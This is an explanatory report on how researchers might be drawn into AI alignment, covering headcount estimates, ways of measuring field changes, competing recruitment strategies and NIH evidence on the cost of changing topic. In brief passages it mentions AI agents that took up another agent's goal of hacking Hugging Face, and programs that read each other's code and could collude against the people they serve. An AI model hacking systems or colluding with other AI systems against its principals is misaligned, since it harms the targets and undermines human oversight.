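# What draws researchers into new fields, and what it implies for AI alignment

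## Alignment research and how movement between fields is measured

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are very capable. Until recently it was a small field. Governments, charities and AI companies now pay to draw scientists into it from other fields, but they disagree about whether grants, better-defined problems, or persuasion and training work best, and some doubt that money can attract the right people at all. Economists and sociologists of science have studied what draws researchers into other fields, where they can follow thousands of careers through grant and publication records. Applying their results to alignment requires establishing what alignment research consists of, how many people do it, and how to tell that a scientist has moved into it.

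Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses a content recommender to explain the basic problem of alignment to fellow mathematicians. A company wants its recommender to benefit users, but nobody defines "benefit", and the engineers score the system by how long people stay on the platform. A video that leaves viewers angry, anxious or misinformed then scores well as long as they keep watching. The system successfully pursues the goal its makers gave it, but that goal differs from what they wanted.

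A better score would not show that a model is safe, because a model can do well throughout training and still act unsafely in a new setting. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several ways this can happen: the inputs change, an adversary writes a hostile prompt, the reward was wrong from the start, or human oversight fails. Unsafe behavior can also do more harm once systems act on their own. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Levine notes that another AI agent, not a person, had given them that goal.

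Alignment, in the narrow sense, is the study of how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions. The related field of AI control is the study of how to prevent such actions even when a system attempts them. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, which announces a grant fund of over £15 million, distinguishes between the two, but the fund supports both. Most counts of the field also combine them, usually under the broader term "AI safety", which includes deliberate misuse by people as well.

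The fund's list of research areas is a fair guide to the disciplines involved. It has eleven entries, according to a call for proposals from CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation. Five are pure theory: information theory and cryptography, complexity theory, economic and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory. Another three are cognitive science, guarantees for reinforcement learning (training by reward), and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). The remaining three are close to everyday machine learning: benchmark design, methods for adjusting a model after its main training and for drawing out its abilities, and experiments on monitoring and attacking AI systems.

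Some of the theoretical links are closer than they look. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. Suppose two programs play one round, each can read the other's source code, and each follows the rule "cooperate if you can prove that your opponent will cooperate with you". They will cooperate, even though the rule looks circular. Ordinary arithmetic can prove that if a proof of mutual cooperation exists, both programs will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a formal system that proves "if this statement is provable, then it is true" also proves the statement itself. So the proof of mutual cooperation exists, and the programs cooperate. Levine offers this as a starting point for thinking about AI agents that deal with one another, and warns that the same transparency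 could let them collude against the people they work for. A logician could extend the result without training a neural network and publish it without using the word "alignment", which makes such work hard to count.

### How many people work on it

No census of the field exists, so the most direct approach is to list every organisation known to work on AI safety and add up their staff. In September 2025 this gave roughly 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The technical group consists of roughly 270 people at non-profits and training programmes, 165 at companies, 130 in university groups and 50 in government, with nearly all of the latter group at the UK's AISI.

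These figures count employees of organisations that present themselves as doing safety work, not everyone who does it. They leave out a professor who works on alignment in an ordinary computer science department, for example. The staff numbers are guesses from websites, and the tally had ten people at one Berkeley centre where an insider counted about eighteen. Chinese groups are mostly missing, which probably matters most for universities. Concordia AI, which tracks Chinese safety research, counted 57 frontier safety papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), and the research groups are concentrated in universities.

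A second estimate of safety staff at the companies is far higher. It comes from *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column (Olson, 2026). Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a second-hand summary, gives Olson's count as about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of the 373 work at OpenAI, whereas the organisation-by-organisation tally puts OpenAI's technical safety staff at 15. Hiring in the intervening six months cannot plausibly explain the gap. The two counts must use different criteria for who does safety work, and neither gives a definition that would let an outsider check.

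Publications are easier to track. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The count excluded workshops, journals and preprints. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, searched a much larger collection and used a deliberately broad definition of safety research that takes in "everything in the ballpark". It found about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023, around 2% of all AI research.

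Counting researchers by their papers adds another problem, because a single paper doesn't show that someone has joined the field. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) classed papers from twelve conferences as safety or ethics and found 9,634 authors whose papers in those categories were purely about safety. Only 1,233 of them had more than one such paper. For the rest, the data do not distinguish a student starting a career in safety from a statistician who helped with one experiment. The dataset's definition of safety is also broad. When Silva and Oduro matched their own labels against it, only 27% of the papers it classed as safety met their narrower definition. Most of the others were general machine learning or work on the reliability of ordinary models.

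Probably between several hundred and a few thousand people work mainly on alignment, and no available method narrows that range much further. The trend is more useful than the total for judging recruitment, and every count that covers several years shows steep growth.

### Why look beyond the companies

Cryptographers and economists can contribute to alignment even though the leading companies already employ hundreds of specialists. Levine divides the making of an AI system into five stages: defining the desired behaviour, measuring it, training, testing and deployment. Machine-learning researchers tend to concentrate on training and testing, and engineers on deployment. The first two stages, where the recommender went wrong, depend on mathematicians, philosophers, economists and others.

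UK AISI makes its case to each discipline separately. Many plans for safe AI have people, or weaker AI systems, supervising stronger ones. Complexity theorists have long studied what a limited checker can verify about the claims of a more powerful party, and UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks them to work out when such supervision leads to good outcomes. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* asks economists to model AI agents as strategic actors, in the hope that this will lead to alignment methods that keep working as the agents become more capable. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* says that it chose areas the existing safety community underrates. The project's backers include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. At least one company with its own alignment team therefore sees some value in funding outside work, though good publicity may also be a motive.

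Alignment research is short of clearly identified projects as well as willing people. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* reports that the company's staff often meet AI researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risks but cannot find concrete technical work to do.

### Telling a move from a new label

To detect when a researcher changes fields, an analyst first has to decide which papers belong to each field. *Identifying AI Research*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared four ways to identify AI papers: searching for keywords, using a database's subject labels, training a classifier on a preprint server's categories, and grouping papers into clusters. The methods gave different results, and the trained classifier did much better than the others. Identifying AI safety papers is harder because, according to ETO's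 *How we define AI safety*, the field has no authoritative definition. ETO wrote its own, had staff use it to label articles over several rounds, and trained a classifier on their labels.

Keywords are the cheapest method and the one most likely to mislead. "Alignment" is also a term for lining up two medical images. The worse trouble comes when authors have a reason to use the word. Consider three invented researchers, before and after a funder announces grants for alignment:

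| Researcher | Work up to 2024 | Work in 2026 | Abstract says "alignment"? | Moved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Protecting image classifiers against altered pixels | Whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Protecting image classifiers against altered pixels | The same experiments on the same images | Yes | No |
| Chen | Mathematical logic | Proofs about programs that read each other's code | No | Yes |

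A keyword count finds two newcomers, which is the correct total, but it wrongly includes Ben and misses Chen. If twenty more researchers like Ben answer the next call, the count will rise to twenty-two without any gain for alignment research.

Ana and Chen have entered the field, since they now work on a problem they did not work on before. Ben has only relabelled his work. He describes it in the new field's terms, usually to qualify for money or attention, without changing it. Relabelling can lead to dilution, a fall in the share of a field's work that addresses its original problem. If ten papers a year dealt with supervising strong models and thirty papers like Ben's join them, that share drops from 100% to 25%, even though nobody has stopped doing the original work. Reframing is a deeper change, in which the field swaps its original question for one that the newcomers' methods can handle,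 so that the ten papers start to be about altered pixels too. Real entrants can cause dilution and reframing as easily as relabellers can, so a recruiter has to watch both the number of papers on the original problem and their share.

It is hard to say how much relabelling goes on in safety research. Silva and Oduro come closest to testing it. Their first pass kept 3,172 papers as safety papers, and a closer reading by a language model removed 990 of them because safety was only a side note. Not all 990 are relabelled work, since the first pass was lenient by design and an honest author may mention safety in passing. The closer reading was also hard to reproduce. When a second language model repeated it, the two agreed on 85% of papers, but scored only 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Where they disagreed, a human reader sided with the first model in 29 of 34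 cases. Whether a paper is really about safety was the least reliable label in the study, though it is the one most needed for measuring relabelling.

A better approach is to compare a researcher's new work with the same person's old work. Reference lists are useful for this because they are harder to disguise than abstracts. Ben's new paper will still cite the literature on altered pixels, with perhaps two alignment papers in the introduction, while most of Ana's references will be new to her. Pivot size uses this kind of comparison to score, from 0 to 1, how far a paper is from its author's earlier work. Roytburg and Miller consider citations a noisy sign of intellectual influence and prefer to look at co-authorship, because they think a co-author has engaged fully with a line of research. But they also dropped everyone with a single paper, which cut 20,690 authors to 4,564. That makes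 sense for mapping how two communities connect, but it would exclude most recent arrivals from a study of recruitment, since they usually have only one paper.

Movement between fields can also be measured by text similarity. Software turns each abstract into a list of numbers, with related abstracts close together, so the positions of an author's papers over time show how their topics change. *Learning representations of learning representations* (2024) applied this method to submissions to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and used it to separate prolific authors who stay on one topic from those who range widely. ICLR also makes rejected papers public, so its records include people who tried to enter a subject and failed, whom most publication data leave out. The method would catch Chen, who never uses the keyword, but it is weaker on Ben because he did his relabelling in the abstract,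 which is the text it compares.

Grant applications show what researchers intend to work on a year or more before publication, and they include applicants who were not funded. But they are also where researchers are most tempted to relabel their existing work. Surveys can ask scientists directly what they work on and why they changed, which no database records. But people who have moved are more likely to answer a questionnaire about moving, and few who have only relabeled their work will say so. An analyst who wants to be confident that a researcher has moved would look for agreement between at least two of these sources, ideally including one that the researcher had no reason to polish.

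### Crediting a lever

Even if a funder could see exactly who has moved into the field, it would not know whether its grant, prize, course or benchmark caused them to move.

Suppose a fund gives grants to 50 researchers from other fields who have never worked on alignment. Two years later, 30 of them are publishing real alignment research, and the fund reports a 60% success rate. But these people applied because alignment already interested them, and some would have moved into the field with other funding or none. The 50 applicants who narrowly missed a grant provide a comparison. If 20 of them are also publishing on alignment, the grants account for about 10 of the 30 moves. At £200,000 a grant, each additional researcher cost £1 million, compared with the £333,000 obtained by dividing the total spent by all 30.

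The 20 people who moved without funding are evidence of a selection effect, a difference that arises because the people who moved were unlike those who stayed, not because of the grants. Comparing grantees with scientists in general would hide this effect. Comparing grantees with their own past does not help much, since the whole field has been growing. Safety papers at the ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's study rose from 160 in 2023 to 1,282 in 2025, so a programme that began in 2023 would have coincided with that growth even if it had no effect.

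Near-miss applicants make a good comparison group because they sought the same funding at the same time as the winners, and reviewers rated their proposals almost as highly. A lottery among qualified applicants would be better, though few funders will run one. For interventions that have no applicants, such as a new benchmark, analysts can compare a field the intervention reached with a similar field it did not. Each method can give a wrong estimate. For example, writing a proposal may itself draw a scientist into a subject. Some rejected applicants would then have moved because of the call for proposals, and comparing them with the winners would underestimate the fund's effect.

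## Four views on how to bring academics into alignment

Choosing how to bring academics into alignment involves guessing why they have stayed away. Their funding for students and equipment may be tied to other topics. Alignment may have lacked problems that their methods could solve. Perhaps nobody has given them a serious argument that advanced AI is dangerous, or shown them how to begin. Or most of them may lack an ability that the work requires and that no grant or course can supply.

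Recruiters disagree about which shortage holds the field back most, but they rarely rely on one explanation. The British fund that pays outsiders also gives them an adviser, and the harshest critic of such payments would still reward good work once it is done.

### Pay them to start

In *The Alignment Project*, a call for grant applications, the UK AI Security Institute argues that alignment needs experts from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before". Such people already have grants, students and reputations in other subjects, so they have something to lose by changing topic. The institute typically offers between £50,000 and £1 million per project, plus computing time from Amazon Web Services on a scale universities can rarely match.

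It also tries to make up for applicants' inexperience. They first submit an expression of interest, and those shortlisted spend four weeks developing a full proposal with a research sponsor. The first round opened on 30 July 2025, and the institute planned to announce its decisions by 19 November, so a cryptographer new to alignment could have won a grant within four months.

The fund has since grown to over £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute, and its advisers give various reasons for wanting a wider range of researchers. Shafi Goldwasser, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants provable guarantees because AI systems are an attractive target for attackers. Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist at New York University, thinks the study of human intelligence can guide the design of aligned systems. Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon's machine-learning department, says the goals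 of alignment are simple to state but will take a great deal of research to make concrete. If he is right, grants have an advantage over prizes and benchmarks, because a grant can pay a researcher to work out what the task should be before others compete at it.

There is also a case for recruiting academics to work on alignment without leaving academia. Researchers worried about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it destroys humanity or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, built their own intellectual community largely outside universities. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, this let them escape academia's drawbacks, but they may also have given up some of its strengths. A fund that pays professors to work on alignment in their own departments could recover some of those strengths.

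The obvious worry is that researchers will relabel their existing work. £500,000 would attract Ben, the invented researcher who repeats his old experiments under a new title, as much as it would attract Ana. His proposal may even look stronger than hers because he already has results.

### Give them a problem their methods fit

Money may also fail to move the researchers a funder wants most. Machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, who now heads the Center for AI Safety, and a co-author argued this in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of posts on how to steer AI research. They pointed to three pioneers of deep learning, the method behind current AI systems. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton had kept university posts alongside their company jobs, and Yoshua Bengio had stayed entirely in academia, though companies would have paid for more of their time. People like these choose problems because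 they find them interesting.

Hendrycks and his co-author did not expect warnings to work much better. Many leading researchers are optimistic about technology and tend to dismiss complaints about its dangers, especially from critics who have contributed little to the field. In the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks said he would rather win the community over with "interesting problems" and make safety work a source of prestige. He also thought that research aimed only at future human-level AI would not attract enough people in time. He had already taken this approach in his 2021 academic paper, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which left out a full discussion of existential risk because many of its intended readers would not have been receptive.

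In machine learning, interesting problems usually have a numerical score. *Pragmatic AI Safety* recommends taking a distant worry, finding a small present-day problem that resembles it, and building a dataset and an automatic measure of success. Researchers can then compare otherwise unrelated methods, detect improvements too small to notice by eye, and test an idea in an afternoon instead of waiting for human judges. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, worked this way for computer vision. Few competitors cared about the labelling task itself, but methods that did well on it also did well on many other tasks.

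The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* explains that a good benchmark is hard to build because its qualities multiply rather than add. Being easy to cheat on can ruin a benchmark even if it is cheap, easy to use and closely tied to a real danger.

Hendrycks and his co-author insist, more firmly than most other recruiters, that a large influx of researchers must not speed up AI's general abilities in the name of safety. Their example is anomaly detection, in which an image classifier has to notice inputs unlike anything in its training data. More accurate classifiers tend to be better at this, so a team could climb a safety ranking just by improving accuracy. On the trend they plotted, though, even a classifier with perfect accuracy would reach only about 88% on the detection score, where 50% is chance. They would count a method as safety progress only if it detected anomalies better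 than its accuracy predicts. Newcomers could apply that test without holding any opinion about existential risk, which makes it well suited to a field with many new members.

Levine has made mathematicians a similar offer. He organises his invitation by mathematical field, so that a logician or a probabilist can start with what they know, and ends each part with an open problem that requires no experience of AI safety, such as how long a proof two cooperating programs would need. He appeals to professional conscience as well as curiosity. He distinguishes "artisanal" mathematicians, who value a theorem for its beauty and the understanding it brings, from "industrial" ones, who work with AI to produce more theorems, and invites both to try being "civic" mathematicians, who ask which theorems are worth the effort of proving. He also thinks mathematicians have marginalised their field before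 by treating cryptography, computational complexity and statistics as other people's subjects, and he hopes they will not do the same with AI safety.

Hendrycks and Levine would both give outsiders a problem to work on, but they disagree about which outsiders to recruit. *Pragmatic AI Safety* treats deep learning as a branch of engineering, in which people try many things and explain the successes afterwards, if at all. Computer-vision researchers spent much of the 1980s treating sight as applied mathematics, and deep learning later displaced most of that work. By this reasoning, Levine's recruits could prove elegant theorems that never help anyone build a safer system. Levine would presumably answer that engineers still need someone to define what they are trying to build. Morgan Rogers argued, in an online exchange with a defender of the engineering approach, that plenty of people already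 do iterative engineering, so safety would gain more if some of them brought their experience to the neglected theory.

The approach has become harder to judge since 2022, because AI systems now solve many well-posed problems themselves. A clearly stated problem may attract a mathematician but leave them little to do. The scarce skill would then be working out how to state the problem, which Levine and Hendrycks propose to do for the newcomers.

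### Persuade them, then supervise a first project

A researcher who joined the field to improve a benchmark score may not notice when the benchmark stops measuring anything dangerous. Someone who understands why the problem matters is more likely to notice, and can choose the next problem without help. Even *Pragmatic AI Safety* concedes part of this. It warns that research only indirectly linked to existential risk can drift away from it, particularly when the researchers never cared about the original aim. It wants people who do care to monitor the field, so someone still has to persuade at least those people that the aim matters.

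Mathematicians have recently become easier to approach about alignment. *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) describes an August 2026 meeting at OpenAI's offices, where several leading mathematicians discussed what AI would leave for them to do. An academic mathematician started a discussion of this opportunity, *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers have long debated. A year earlier, the poster had met "incredulous stares" when explaining the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on why superhuman AI could kill everyone. Colleagues were now just as incredulous, but they also asked what they should do.

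The poster states the worry when AI comes up and points people to the book. This has led about 20 friends, colleagues and students, who already trusted the poster, to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 5%. The figure doesn't show whether any of them changed their research. The poster doubts that the method would work as well on near-strangers, since it can take some force to keep people from switching to more comfortable topics. Another participant thought that recommending a whole book fails without a long preamble or unusual social leverage, and preferred short articles. Someone else proposed sending contacts one of two introductions at random to see which worked better, an easy experiment that more recruiters could run.

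Persuasion alone leaves newcomers worried but without a project. The poster admitted having no good answer to "So what should I do now?" Advocates of training would have newcomers start with a research project supervised by someone already working in the field. A supervisor can explain why a promising idea has already failed, or point out that a result holds only because of a convenient assumption. Outsiders would struggle to learn such things from papers, since few researchers publish their failed attempts. Fellowships that pair newcomers with a mentor for several months follow this model, and the British fund's four weeks with a research sponsor are a lighter version.

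Supervision is slow, though. Rogers, drawing on first- and second-hand experience, says it is hard to teach the skills of detailed work to a student who prefers broad vision, or the reverse. An established professor may need the same help and be less willing to accept it. The supply of supervisors can then limit how many people enter the field, even if a campaign persuades many more to apply. In the LessWrong discussion, a mathematician leaving a postdoctoral post for AI safety reported that Resolution, a new research organisation, had stopped taking applications for its learning-theory team because it had received too many.

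### Expect little from most outsiders

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected all of these plans in *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He had worked on AI risk for two decades by then. He wrote that a funder cannot pay eminent people from other fields $5 million each and expect great alignment work. They earned their reputations in fields where everyone can soon see whether a result is right, and they may do much worse without that quick feedback. They also chose fields where their talent would show, which may not have been where humanity most needed it. He also thinks the ability that alignment requires is rare everywhere, so a famous physicist probably lacks it too.

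The ability Yudkowsky has in mind is noticing a lethal difficulty before anyone points it out. He worked out the danger on his own, and he doubts that people who waited for an argument will do real alignment work. He does not know how to teach the skill. If he is right, a persuasion campaign recruits the people who failed to notice the danger without help.

He also distrusts publishable problems. He thinks that most people in AI safety choose tasks that let them appear to succeed, publish a paper and get more funding, and that the field could not recognise real progress if someone made it. On this view, a billion dollars would buy mostly noise, which would drown out the little progress there was.

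He concedes that highly talented people who are genuinely interested and have done the reading, especially those still in their twenties, have a better chance of contributing than a random person. He would also put somewhat more hope in a credible promise to pay a great deal for good work after it is done, kept separate from advances to people who might do it. He imagines that in a world that survives AI, half the people heading for string theory would have gone into alignment instead and made real progress, so he evidently does not think that training in physics disqualifies anyone.

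His own objection also applies to paying for past work, since somebody still has to recognise which work is good, and he says funders cannot do that without his help. This also makes his view hard to test. If hardly anyone can tell good alignment research from bad, a panel's praise or criticism of a newcomer's paper doesn't show whether the paper is good.

Hendrycks accepts much of the point about eminent outsiders. *Pragmatic AI Safety* observes that Michael Jordan never became a top baseball player, and that most leading figures in machine learning before deep learning no longer stood out after it. Hendrycks and his co-author conclude that people shouldn't by default expect success in one area to carry over to another. They would count a large impact in two or more distinct areas as evidence that someone's ability transfers. Few researchers have had such an impact, so they think the best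 a recruiter can often do is pick people who have shown extreme competence in their specific research area.

Yudkowsky mostly predicts waste, but some participants in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* feared that growth would do damage. One of them (Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, according to a later comment) argued that the people with the best strategic judgement saw the danger early and joined first. Each later wave would probably have worse judgement, so the average would fall as awareness spread.

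Whether a falling average matters depends on who makes the decisions. Suppose a field has 50 researchers, and half of them can tell whether a paper bears on the real danger. Another 450 people join, and one in ten of them can tell. The number of good judges rises from 25 to 70, but their share falls from 50% to 14%. If a conference assigns each paper two reviewers at random, the chance that at least one is a good judge drops from about 75% to 26%. If the newcomers instead defer to the 70, the field has gained. One participant expected something like deference, because institutions routinely let a few people with good judgement direct many with technical skill. Dai replied that even the early arrivals were not that good, since until late 2025 nobody had written down one of the subject's basic distinctions, between safety problems that are easy for others to grasp and those that are not.

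TsviBT, a former alignment researcher who had been away from the field for a couple of years, went further in the same discussion. MIRI used to tell people that alignment was more a mathematical problem than a programming one, but he would now call it a philosophical problem about what minds are. He doubts that anyone can direct newcomers to the parts that matter, because few people will stick with a large unanswered question for years without replacing it with a smaller one. He thinks that even three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would not come close to a solution. He acknowledged that he might be deluded.

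In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, TsviBT argues that the most important problems tend to be hard to explain to others, so people who work on them are less likely to get funding, posts, mentors or collaborators. This is another reason to expect money to go to less important problems, since a grant panel, like a newcomer, would pass over a project that is hard to explain.

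A commenter who had looked at the problems as mathematics raised a less sweeping doubt. Some are probably intractable because they ask for proofs about arbitrary computer programs, and mathematicians make progress on such objects only when there is more structure. Others are not well defined. For example, researchers in decision theory want to reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, but there is no agreed account of what that means. Someone would have to make these questions precise enough to work on while keeping them relevant to AI. A working mathematician in the discussion agreed. This doesn't rule out Levine's approach, but it suggests that he has taken on the hardest part of the job himself.

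The poster who had started the discussion then explained that recruiting mathematicians to alignment was only a "stretch goal". Many academics were considering jobs at the leading AI companies without having heard the basic arguments about existential risk. The poster thought it would be far easier to talk a substantial fraction of them out of taking those jobs than to direct them into technical alignment work. Most of Yudkowsky's objections do not apply to this plan, because turning down a job requires no grant, no supervisor and nobody to judge the quality of the work.

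Others saw difficulties with this too. One participant thought that people find it easier to take in what they should do than what they shouldn't, and that they resist admitting a problem exists when they see no way to act on it. It is also unclear what counts as staying away. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, announced in July 2026 that he was joining OpenAI's safety work. His move would count as a gain in alignment researchers, but as a loss to someone who wants academics to avoid the companies.

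### Where the views part

The most practical disagreement is about how much money influences what researchers work on. The UK AI Security Institute's fund can succeed without attracting anyone like Hinton. It needs enough competent people who would change topic for a few hundred thousand pounds. Hendrycks could be right about a field's top researchers and wrong about those just below them, so it matters who changes topic as well as how many do.

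The success of well-posed problems as a recruiting tool depends on what people do after they solve one. A participant in the LessWrong discussion asked whether an older strategy of turning open alignment questions into neat mathematical puzzles had drawn in anyone who would otherwise have ignored the broader arguments. The participant also asked whether any such recruits came to take those arguments seriously, or at least produced something useful. Researchers who leave when the puzzles run out may still have been worth recruiting, but the field will need a steady supply of new puzzles to attract their replacements.

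The sceptics disagree with everyone else about the quality of newcomers' work, and this is the hardest of these disputes to settle. Yudkowsky would not accept citations or conference acceptances as evidence, since he thinks the people who cite and review cannot tell good work from bad. Hendrycks would accept success on a sound benchmark. A test that both could respect would have to be independent of the field's opinion of itself. It could perhaps check whether a method still works on a new AI system that its inventors never saw.

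Even newcomers who do good work could dilute the field or reframe its original question. Hendrycks wants people who care about existential risk to stay in the field and guard against this. Dai's argument implies that each successful round of recruitment would make those people a smaller minority.

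## What it costs to change an established scientist's topic

Whether a few hundred thousand pounds can move a professor into alignment depends on the cost of changing topic. The most direct estimate of such a cost comes from American biomedicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied applicants to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and concluded that it takes a substantial amount of expected funding to get a scientist to change topic even slightly.

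Scientists can propose almost any biomedical idea in the NIH's open competitions. The agency also runs targeted calls, known as Requests for Applications. Myers explains in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, an essay he wrote before the article came out, that each call sets aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as therapy for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. NIH staff told him that they use these calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants. An alignment fund similarly aims to get people to take up a subject that few of them chose unprompted.

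### Reading a price from who applies

Myers inferred the price of getting scientists to change topics from which funding calls they answered and which they ignored, rather than by asking them. To do this, he had to measure how far each call was from each scientist's past work.

He used the algorithm behind the "related articles" feature of PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. It rates two documents as similar when both repeatedly mention topics that are rare elsewhere. Two abstracts that keep mentioning dengue and rhesus monkeys therefore score much higher than two that both mention cells. The algorithm gives a topic more weight in a document the more often it occurs there and the rarer it is in the whole literature. To calculate the similarity score, it multiplies each topic's weights in the two documents and adds up the products.

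Myers scored the text of each call against each scientist's publications, which gave him about 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call. Scientists applied in only 5.5 of every 10,000 pairs. He then estimated an equation of roughly this form:

chance of applying = *a* × similarity + *b* × money on offer − *c* × expected rivals + other features of the call and the scientist

The price of distance is the ratio of *a* to *b*. Suppose 20 in 10,000 scientists apply to a $2 million call close to their work, and 5 in 10,000 apply to a $2 million call further away. If the second call would need $8 million to attract 20 in 10,000, it takes four times as much money to make up for the extra distance.

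A larger purse also attracts more rivals, which makes a call less attractive to each scientist. Myers could see how many scientists applied to a call, but not how many rivals each scientist had expected. He estimated that number by predicting every scientist's chance of applying, based on the purse, the call's features and the scientist's similarity to the call, and then adding up the predictions for each scientist's rivals. He would have underestimated the effect of money if he had ignored expected competition, and accounting for it raised his estimate by about 70%.

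Similarity still mattered far more than money. In that version of the model, a call one standard deviation closer to a scientist's work raised the chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000, and a purse one standard deviation larger raised it by 4.1 in 10,000. The appendix tests other ways of scoring similarity and finds effects between about three and nine times that of money. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the article, reports that the effect of being in the top 1% for similarity is roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile. Scientists whose work is only fairly close to the topic are therefore hardly more likely to apply than those whose work is unrelated.

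Part of the reason is that scientists could get funding without changing topics. A virologist could pass over a well-funded call for brain tumour research and ask the same agency for money to keep studying viruses. Targeted grants were larger, but by far less than fourfold. According to Myers, their first-year awards were about 9% larger than open awards in the same research area, and about 22% larger when he compared grants to the same scientist.

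Retooling is also expensive, since a single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. A scientist who changes topic also loses some of the specialised knowledge that helps in finding and judging ideas, and may prefer the old subject. Myers's price reflects all of these factors. The NIH aims its calls at neglected areas, so if scientists avoid those areas because they find them dull or unpromising, part of the price reflects dislike of the new topic rather than the difficulty of changing. Myers raises this problem himself, and notes that lobbying by disease advocates also shapes the calls and probably favours topics with good scientific prospects, which would affect the price in the opposite direction.

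### What $4 million buys

Myers estimates that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million in return for changing topic by 30%. The percentage measures how different the new project is from the scientist's earlier work, not the share of time spent on something new or how far the scientist moves into another discipline. ACSH, an advocacy group that summarised the working paper, gives the example of a researcher who tests a vaccine for one virus in a particular animal and is asked to work on a vaccine for a different virus, using the same animal and approach.

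The online appendix to the article has a similar example, measured in standard deviations. A team has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A next project one standard deviation closer than average to that work might test a dengue vaccine in the same species. An average next project would test a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, again in rhesus monkeys. Most outsiders would hardly see that as a change of topic, but Myers estimates that the team would need four times the expected funding to choose it over the closer project.

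"Expected" funding means the size of the award multiplied by the chance of winning it. With a one-in-four chance, an expected $4 million would take a $16 million award, while the average NIH award in one of Myers's comparisons came to about $1.9 million over its whole life. The $4 million figure is less firm than it looks, because it comes from the essay, where a chart shows a shaded range around the estimates. The 2018 working paper put the cost of a change of one standard deviation at an extra $1 million a year, according to its abstract, which is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The published version omits the dollar amount from its abstract, but the fourfold ratio is still in its appendix.

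The $4 million estimate is for persuading a typical scientist to make a 30% change that he or she would not otherwise have chosen. Myers describes changes of that size as common in his data, and scientists often make them without such an offer. A good idea in a neighbouring area is enough to make a scientist move. A fund that needs thirty people can look for the thirty who would move for the least money, so it need not pay the typical price. The high average suggests that such people will be scarce and mostly close to the topic already.

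### Whether the change lasts

Myers also studied what happened to scientists who won. Simply comparing winners with losers would mislead, because better proposals win more often, so he used budget differences between NIH institutes. Panels organised by scientific subject score the proposals, but separate institutes, each with its own budget, pay for them. Two equally good proposals can therefore have different chances if one institute has more money to spend that year.

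Applicants who won funding published more than unsuccessful applicants of equal quality, and their papers were closer to the aims of the funding call. Both differences faded after four to five years. Myers concludes that a lasting change of focus may take much larger sums. He measured the shift through the text of publications, so some of it could be scientists describing their work differently rather than changing it.

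Myers also found a reason to think targeted calls are worth the money. He writes in his published abstract that the additional cost "may be more than offset by more productive scientists pursuing these grants". This greater productivity is hard to see in applicants' earlier records. According to his appendix, applicants to targeted and open competitions both averaged about 17 papers as first or last author before applying. Afterwards, the targeted applicants averaged 10.3 such papers and the open applicants 9.0. These raw averages mix winners with losers. They fit his argument, but they do not show that a funder could have identified the more productive group in advance.

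Later studies mostly agree that scientists drift back. Madsen and Nielsen, in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, took the question outside medicine by matching 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. Those on thematic grants, where the funder proposes the aims, changed their interests slightly more than those who had proposed their own, and both groups tended to return to their earlier interests when the money ran out. The Research on Research Institute compared targeted with open grants from the main Norwegian and Swiss funders, looking at everything the lead scientists published before, during and after the award, as RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* explains. Targeted calls did not change what scientists studied in the longer term, according to Science|Business' *Study casts doubt on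 whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape...*

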